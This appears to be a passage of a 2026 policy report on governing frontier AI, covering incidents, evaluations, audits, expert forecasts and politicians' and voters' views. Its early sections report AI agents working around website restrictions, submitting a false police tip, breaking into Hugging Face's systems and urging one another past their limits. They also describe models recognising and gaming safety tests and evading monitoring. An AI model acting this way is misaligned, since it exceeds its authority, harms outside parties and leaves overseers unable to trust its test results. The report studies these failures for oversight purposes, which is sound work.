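Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found the cases itself and called their impact minimal.

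In July a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably didn't damage an investigation. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

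In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. There is no public report of harm to outsiders. In this case the safety tests worked, and OpenAI held back a model it had a strong commercial reason to release. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The public has no independent way to judge how much safer the successor is, because OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

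### What a passed safety test is worth

Decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra depend on tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Frontier models increasingly detect these tests and adjust their behaviour, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the results may understate how badly a model would behave in real work.

A model's ability to recognise tests casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If a model sabotages a project during a test, its developer has found a problem, whether or not the model recognised the test. If it behaves well, it may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Repeating the test does not help much if the model recognises it every time. A better score for a newer model is also ambiguous, because the model may have become safer or better at recognising tests.

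In the Hugging Face case, the agents knew they were being evaluated and behaved worse because of it, reasoning at length about how to satisfy the grader. OpenAI later found that the rate at which models tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than the product customers use. An official who receives a test result needs to know which safeguards were on, how long the model could work on each task, and whether its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

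Records of what models do in ordinary work are a useful supplement to tests, because the models have less reason to suspect they are being tested. Developers can also test their monitoring by instructing an AI to sabotage a research project and counting how often the monitoring catches it. This shows how likely the company would be to notice sabotage, but not whether the model would try it unprompted.

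### Loss of control or poor supervision

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as a "warning shot", evidence that loss of control is now possible. No person directed the attack. AI agents divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group. At least one recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its instructions and paused, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. The behaviour came partly from training. During a training run that contributed to the model, the training process reinforced attempts to probe off-limits systems, and these attempts became more common.

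Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this language understates companies' responsibility. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), he argues that AI agents do not "go rogue". Software with a fixed goal will try whatever nobody has ruled out, and computer scientists have known this for decades. He points out that Claude has also hacked four companies' systems and Google's Gemini has hacked three. He says the developers failed to set limits, and that talk of rogue machines suggests they could have done little about it.

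Much of OpenAI's own report supports him. The company gave its agents hundreds of tasks that might have been impossible, switched off protections that it uses for customers, and missed warnings for weeks. It also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some scepticism, because the company already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring.

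Desai's reading better explains how the attack happened, but it is less reassuring about the future, because companies will keep making ordinary mistakes as models become more capable. The agents in July were only trying to get test answers, and Hugging Face's security team could shut them out. Chan and colleagues worry about more capable agents that keep running outside their developer's systems, where nobody can simply switch them off. The incident does not show how likely that is.

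The two readings lead to partly different policies. If the problem is poor supervision, governments can require monitoring, prompt reporting and clear authority to stop a test, and can make companies pay for the damage they cause. The 2026 incidents justify all of these measures. If better supervision cannot keep up with the models, governments would have to limit what companies build. The incidents suggest that such limits may be needed but do not establish it.

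### What companies should report

Nearly all public information about these cases comes from companies that chose to publish it or give outsiders access. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to measure. OpenAI itself wants the law to require frontier companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

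The March paper by Chan and colleagues proposes 14 measures and recommends using them in combination, since each can mislead on its own. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. The indicators below, which draw on that paper and on a September paper led by Chan about an intelligence explosion, would be the most useful to a government.

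| Indicator | What it would help officials judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of R&D that AI completes with little supervision | How close research is to full automation | Companies may define "little supervision" differently |
| Spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers | Whether scarce compute is limiting progress, and the returns to research effort | The figures are commercially sensitive |
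| AI performance on safety research compared with capabilities research | Whether safety work is keeping pace | Progress on safety is harder to measure |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and the actions it can take without approval | How much control people still have | Staff have to agree on which decisions count |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Whether review catches mistakes | Companies need a system for tracking AI-produced work |
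| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | How much oversight the systems need | The count includes only the attempts that someone detects |

The last row needs careful handling because a company that installs better monitoring will report more incidents, and a regulator that punishes high numbers will encourage companies to monitor less. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but a total could hide one reckless company, so officials would need to see each company's figures.

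Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which companies already track. It captures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One weakness is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much better AI researcher.

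### Auditors and resident inspectors

Reports are only useful if someone can check them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information is not enough to make this possible, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. They propose independent auditors with secure access to models, training processes, compute records and staff. An audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Internal use matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended to be a product.

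Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they would see more private information and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels.

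Independence is difficult when the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, but it worked there by invitation and had to accept the company's redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms for auditors, mandatory disclosure of their financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal would also let auditors publish a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Governments should insist on this last arrangement, because it would let officials examine the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report without revealing it to competitors.

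Even a good audit can go out of date within days because companies change their models and software so often. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could place independent supervisors inside some AI companies. They compare this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners at the largest national banks. Anthropic plans a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from several organisations would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which it cannot do with inspections required by law.

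A resident inspector at OpenAI could have seen the observations from late May and asked why the evaluation continued after the alarm on 27 June. This might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own experts missed the significance of what they saw. But unlike them, the inspector would have had no test to finish and would have had a duty to tell someone outside the company.

The comparison with nuclear plants and banks is limited because their inspectors work from detailed rules and decades of experience, while AI companies change their systems within weeks and have few agreed safety standards. Governments would also struggle to hire enough people with the right skills, and inspectors who spend years at one company may adopt its views, so they should rotate. At first, inspectors would mostly observe and report. The law would still have to specify in advance whom they call when they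 see something dangerous, and whether that person can order the company to stop.

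## Expert surveys and forecasts: how far researchers agree

Governments can learn what AI systems do now from company records and inspections, but they rely heavily on expert opinion to judge what AI may do in ten or thirty years. Researchers have surveyed AI experts repeatedly since 2016, and the answers vary so much that officials could cite them in support of almost any policy. The surveys are still useful, partly because they show how much an expert's answer depends on the question.

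### What researchers said in 2023

The largest published survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is now three years old. In autumn 2023, it received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. It asked in two ways when human-level AI would arrive.

| | "High-level machine intelligence" | "Full automation of labor" |
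|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| What came first | An instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption | Questions about four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
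| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The median dates for when machines could do every task and every job are 69 years apart. They should be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Respondents may have imagined employers actually replacing surgeons, although both questions told them to consider only what would be feasible. Thinking about particular jobs may also have made them more cautious.

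The way the question was asked affected the forecasts too. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. The well-known date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

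Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Other respondents, asked for the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10 percent. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. Across four such questions, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

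Few surveys ask about superintelligence directly. This survey came close by asking how soon AI would be vastly better than people at all professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance of this happening within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. The same group thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong, a view that had hardly changed since 2016.

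Researchers agreed more about what to do than about what would happen. About 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But researchers were split on the pace of AI progress, with 35 percent preferring it to be slower than it was, 38 percent faster and 27 percent unchanged.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the most useful recent dates. The institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). In April and May, the panel forecast when a demanding version of AGI would arrive. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation,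 on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it would happen by 2065.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. The panel was also predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is developed. An AI that did all the research inside one company would not count as AGI if the company did not sell it or if the AI was poor at, say, law. Officials therefore cannot use the forecast to judge when AI-driven research might begin to accelerate.

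*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses a milestone closer to that question, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier this year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed the panel in May and June about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Part of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will progress. The median expert also gave a 62 percent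 chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

AI company staff expect much faster change than either group. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compared the company's employees with the American public. Among staff, 91 percent expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The study surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026).

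The two groups seem to think about the economy in similar ways. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, points out that they also largely agreed on what AI can do today. They differ on how much they think AI will improve and how much time it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of other adults said it cut the time for a task by three-quarters or more. Anthropic's staff work with better tools than most people have, so their experience may show what others will see later. They also chose to join a company whose founders expected very powerful AI, and many of them will be richer if it arrives.

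### Who answers, and why they disagree

A survey's result can depend more on who takes part than on anything they have learned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event on AI and extinction, using a question almost identical to the 2023 survey's question on extinction. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the researchers' median of 5 percent. AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys and the wording differed slightly, but people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are obviously not typical. The same problem affects expert surveys but is harder to see, since nobody knows what the 85 percent who did not respond to the 2023 invitation would have said.

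For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

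The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that any effort to persuade sceptics should start by explaining such ideas better. That may be right, but the survey cannot show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because worried people also have more reason to learn them. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through an AI safety fellowship, and they knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

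More debate might not do much to resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Governments that wait for experts to agree may not act before the outcome is known.

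Even professionals can misreport survey data. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict how panel members would later judge the pace of AI progress, and at first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Officials should ask for the exact question before they quote a figure.

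### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most of those that were wrong underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The table combines some of his cases with one from the institute's panel.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
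| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 percent solved by the end of 2026 (Todd in August 2025, higher than most of the panel) | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
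| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | November 2026 |
| Economic growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Progress on the hardest part of FrontierMath was faster still. The best score was about 5 percent when that part came out in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6 percent, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

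The forecast about unsolved problems was the least accurate. In 2023, researchers estimated that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A second survey a year later, after rapid progress, gave no earlier estimate. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came less than two years after that survey. The institute's panel was closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or give substantial help, by 2040. An early success is what one would expect if that forecast was too cautious, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

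An older exercise supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters, and by mid-2025 it could check 38 of the questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. Their good general forecasting record evidently did little to prevent this.

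Moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount would be a mistake. Forecasters were most wrong about tests, software and mathematics, where AI can practise on problems with checkable answers. They were right that the wider economy would look much the same by now, and the demanding AGI milestone depends on ordinary professional work as well as mathematics. Todd also chose which predictions to score, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Still, an official who has to guess whether the experts' dates are too early or too late should guess that they are too late.

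### Open statements, sceptics and company interests

Many experts have made their views public by signing open letters. In May 2023, a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was easy to sign because it committed nobody to anything. In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute statement went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the three company heads were not among the initial signatories. Surveys are better evidence of how common the concern is among researchers, because nobody counts the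 people who decline to sign a letter.

Prominent researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe span almost the full possible range. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero. Some sceptics doubt that AI will advance quickly, and others doubt that very capable AI would be dangerous. Recent events have mainly weakened the first group's case. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make great progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But mathematical ability, even enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is little evidence of whether AI systems will resist being switched off, so the second group's case is largely unaffected.

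Critics also suspect the companies of talking up their technology because they profit from it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". The suspicion is reasonable, because predictions of enormous power attract investors and recruits. Even warnings that a product might endanger the world can help sales by making it sound impressive. Warnings can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

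Company leaders' motive to exaggerate does not make their claims false, however, and their past forecasts partly support their credibility. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. By October 2026, Todd judged that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic, because events they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18. That is a better record than the superforecasters', although it covers only 18 months and does not test the leaders' claims about superintelligence.

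The companies' record on speed also does not make them reliable on safety, where they have an interest in playing down the risks. Officials should give most weight to statements that go against a company's interest, such as an admission that its own model broke out of a test, and to warnings from people with no stake in the industry. Bengio, a university professor, is at least as worried as the companies are.

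### How to use divided opinion

A median date, which reduces hundreds of answers to one number, is a poor basis for a plan. If a government needs five years to pass a law and build a competent testing office, and wants to be ready by 2050, the median expert's date for AGI, it would start in 2045. On the same panel's figures, there is about a 20 percent chance that AGI would have arrived by 2039, six years before the work began. Because being late could do far more harm than being early, officials should pick the earliest date with a probability they are unwilling to ignore, and count back from there. If they are unwilling to ignore a 20 percent chance, a five-year programme has to start by 2034. Since recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, and AI could transform research well before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, there is a good case for starting much sooner.

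Medians also hide minority warnings. If nine out of ten advisers put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 91 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 10 percent. An official with no reason to trust one adviser more than another should use the mean to estimate the risk. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent. But a few extreme or careless answers can move a mean a long way, so it helps to look at both.

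Even the lower figure is large by the standards of public safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable when an industry imposes it on the public. One version of the 2023 extinction question covered only the next 100 years, and its median answer was also 5 percent. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times the British limit, and a 10 percent risk would be about ten times the limit. The comparison is rough, because the survey question included disempowerment as well as death, and AI researchers are mostly guessing, while safety engineers calculate their figures from records of failures. But uncertainty doesn't usually exempt an industry from safety rules. The operator of a chemical plant has to show that the risk is acceptably low before the plant can open, and could not do so if its own engineers'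 estimates ranged from zero to 99 percent.

A small probability can also justify finding out more before doing anything drastic. In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid large enough to devastate a city, and by late January they had calculated a just over 1 percent chance of it hitting Earth in 2032, which triggered an international warning. As observatories kept tracking it, the estimate rose to about 3 percent, then fell almost to zero within another week. No government had to launch a mission or evacuate anyone. The risk from AI is harder to measure than an asteroid's orbit and depends on what companies and governments do, so a few weeks of observation will not settle it. The example still supports spending on measurement and emergency plans at probabilities well below those AI researchers give.

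Governments can get more out of forecasters by repeatedly asking narrower questions, such as when AI will complete a certain kind of research task unaided. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year in the previous six. A jump like that is a reason to review existing plans even if the date is wrong. Frequent forecasts are also becoming cheap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten AI systems did about as well as ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the professionals had won clearly a year earlier. A ministry could put hundreds of short-range questions to such systems every week and record which ones they get wrong.

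## Politicians, officials and voters: measuring the gap between concern and policy

Surveys, hearings and polls from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what security officials, legislators and voters think about advanced AI. Most of the officials and voters who answered were worried, but few legislators had said much about advanced AI in public, and governments had done less than that level of worry would suggest. Groups that want stronger action produced or funded much of this evidence, so it matters who answered and exactly what they were asked.

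### What national security practitioners think

The best data on officials come from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

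The researchers found participants through professional networks and personal recommendations, and they acknowledge that people who already consider AI important are probably over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the project. The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains.

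| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 80 percent of respondents expect them by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher |
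| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents put it below 1 percent |

The practitioners' median date for AGI is 18 years earlier than the one the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave in the spring. The institute's more demanding definition of AGI explains part of the difference. Few of them build AI systems, so their date is better evidence of what officials expect than of what will happen.

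Most respondents evidently don't think AI outside human control would necessarily be a disaster. Their median estimate of the chance of this happening within ten years was one in three, but most put the chance of extinction below one in a hundred. On a loose reading of "outside human control", the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July already fit that description for a few days.

Summaries of the survey have overstated its results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median of 33 percent does not support that. The survey's most quoted figure is that 61 percent consider the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 of the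 111 respondents gave usable answers to both of the questions used to calculate it. The percentages imply that 25 of the 56, fewer than half, put the risk above their own limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it below, so the 61 percent refers to 34 people.

Worried respondents did not generally want to slow down. When asked to weigh speed of development against safety, 38 percent chose a balance, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. In a sample this size, the gap between the last two groups is about three people. Respondents agreed much more on specific limits. Almost all (96 percent) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Only 10 percent would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most likely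 to lead to superintelligence.

Respondents were also unimpressed by the government's readiness. They most often named speed of response (59 percent) and legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent) as weaknesses in defending against AI threats. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. In an optional section on cybersecurity, 42 people rated the chances of regaining control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and none of them was highly confident.

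### What legislators have said

Members of Congress are harder to survey, but their public statements are easy to collect. In January 2026, one researcher spent a few hundred dollars having Claude search the web for every member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction, and how much they focused on competition with China. About 20 of the 535 members appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members.

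These numbers are rough. The researcher checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores, and a differently worded instruction could have changed them. Some members qualified on thin evidence. In the quotation given for Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, he says only that AI is likely to be among the century's most consequential technologies, and many people who don't expect AGI would agree. The method could also miss members who worry in private or speak mainly to local audiences. But even if it missed half of the members who take AGI seriously, they would still be fewer than one in ten.

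Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party, although the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats. About a third of the members on the list cared mainly about beating China, so the number who both expected AGI and worried about its safety was probably closer to a dozen than to 20.

Some members of Congress have spoken more bluntly in committee. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including America, could create an independent superintelligence that threatened everyone. Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, which reported these remarks, said such awareness would have been unthinkable a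 few months earlier. In the same week, however, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible limits in place, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Even among members interested enough to attend, superintelligence was one subject among many. Other members raised deepfake pornography, energy use and civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, and Burlison asked what districts should do to attract AI firms.

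The most detailed account of how legislators react comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez began meeting British parliamentarians in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reported that about 80 to 85 percent of those she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". Even so, a third of the legislators backed ControlAI's campaign statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

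García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had held 140 introductory briefings and the statement had more than 100 supporters. The first staffers and MPs to see the statement had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and the campaign spread with less effort. She noticed little difference between the parties. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, puts the current success rate at about one in two.

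ControlAI is describing its own success, and legislators who accept a meeting are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the invitation. The legislators who support it are still well under a tenth of the members of Britain's parliament and devolved legislatures. But its experience suggests that many legislators are silent because nobody has explained the issue to them, not because they have considered it and disagreed. A 45-minute meeting could hardly have changed so many firmly held positions.

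### What voters think

American voters are more consistently worried than their representatives. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes that poll in its comparison of five surveys.

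Support for drastic measures is also high. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. Because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the result doesn't show how many voters support each. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 87 percent would require developers to prove their systems safe before release.

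People who tell pollsters that AI threatens human survival can still base their vote on other issues, such as grocery prices. When candidates in the November midterm elections talked about AI, they mostly discussed job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Concern about superintelligence therefore appears to be widespread but weak, and politicians lose few votes by ignoring it, at least for now.

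### Why concern has not become policy

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that AI advances faster than legislatures act. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He thinks the recent steps towards regulation are at least a year behind the technology.

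Slow lawmaking doesn't explain why governments neglect preparations that need no new law. A department can often hire testers, write a crisis plan or run an exercise under powers it already has. At the launch of the practitioners' survey, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that Congress was unusually slow at the time, so people should work out what existing executive powers allow.

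The pace of legislation explains even less of the gap in Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass an urgent bill within weeks. When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, rejected the idea rather than asking for more time (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). She argued that Britain should aim to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, which she said "will keep us safest of all" (quoted in the Church Times).

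Doubt that companies can build what they say they are building may partly explain the gap between concern and policy, at least among generalists. García Martínez sometimes heard parliamentarians argue that chief executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. In January the British government told the Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). But doubt is a poor explanation for the security specialists, four-fifths of whom expect AGI by 2035. Nor does belief always lead to legislation. In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". A year later his government had still not introduced binding rules for the most powerful systems.

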